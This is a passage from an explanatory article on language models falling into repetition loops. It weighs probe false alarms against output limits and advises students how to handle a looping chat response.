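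False alarms reduce the benefit. With Apertus, 3.2% of responses looped, and the basic probe wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In 1,000 responses, it would flag all 32 loops and about 54 responses that were not loops by the study's definition. If the software restarted every flagged response, more than half of the restarts would make the student wait again unnecessarily. Some of those 54 responses may have repeated themselves before stopping normally, so the number of unnecessary restarts could be lower.

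An output limit is simpler. At 54 tokens a second, a limit of 300 tokens, or about 225 words, would end a loop within six seconds and still leave room for an 80-word answer. But it could cut off a longer explanation before its conclusion, and a reasoning model might use all 300 tokens before starting its visible answer.

In an ordinary chat app, a student can press stop when a sentence appears a second time. The text before the loop may already contain a full answer. If it doesn't, starting a new chat is probably better than asking the model to continue, because the repeated text stays in the old conversation and makes further copies more likely. When Pipis and colleagues had OpenThinker3-1.5B continue the letter problem from just before its final loop, all five greedy attempts got stuck again. A fresh attempt at the kidney question with an 80-word cap would take about 26 seconds to generate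 and read at GPT-6 Astra's default effort, plus the time to enter the question. If the loop is in a hidden trace, a student with six minutes has to decide how long to wait.
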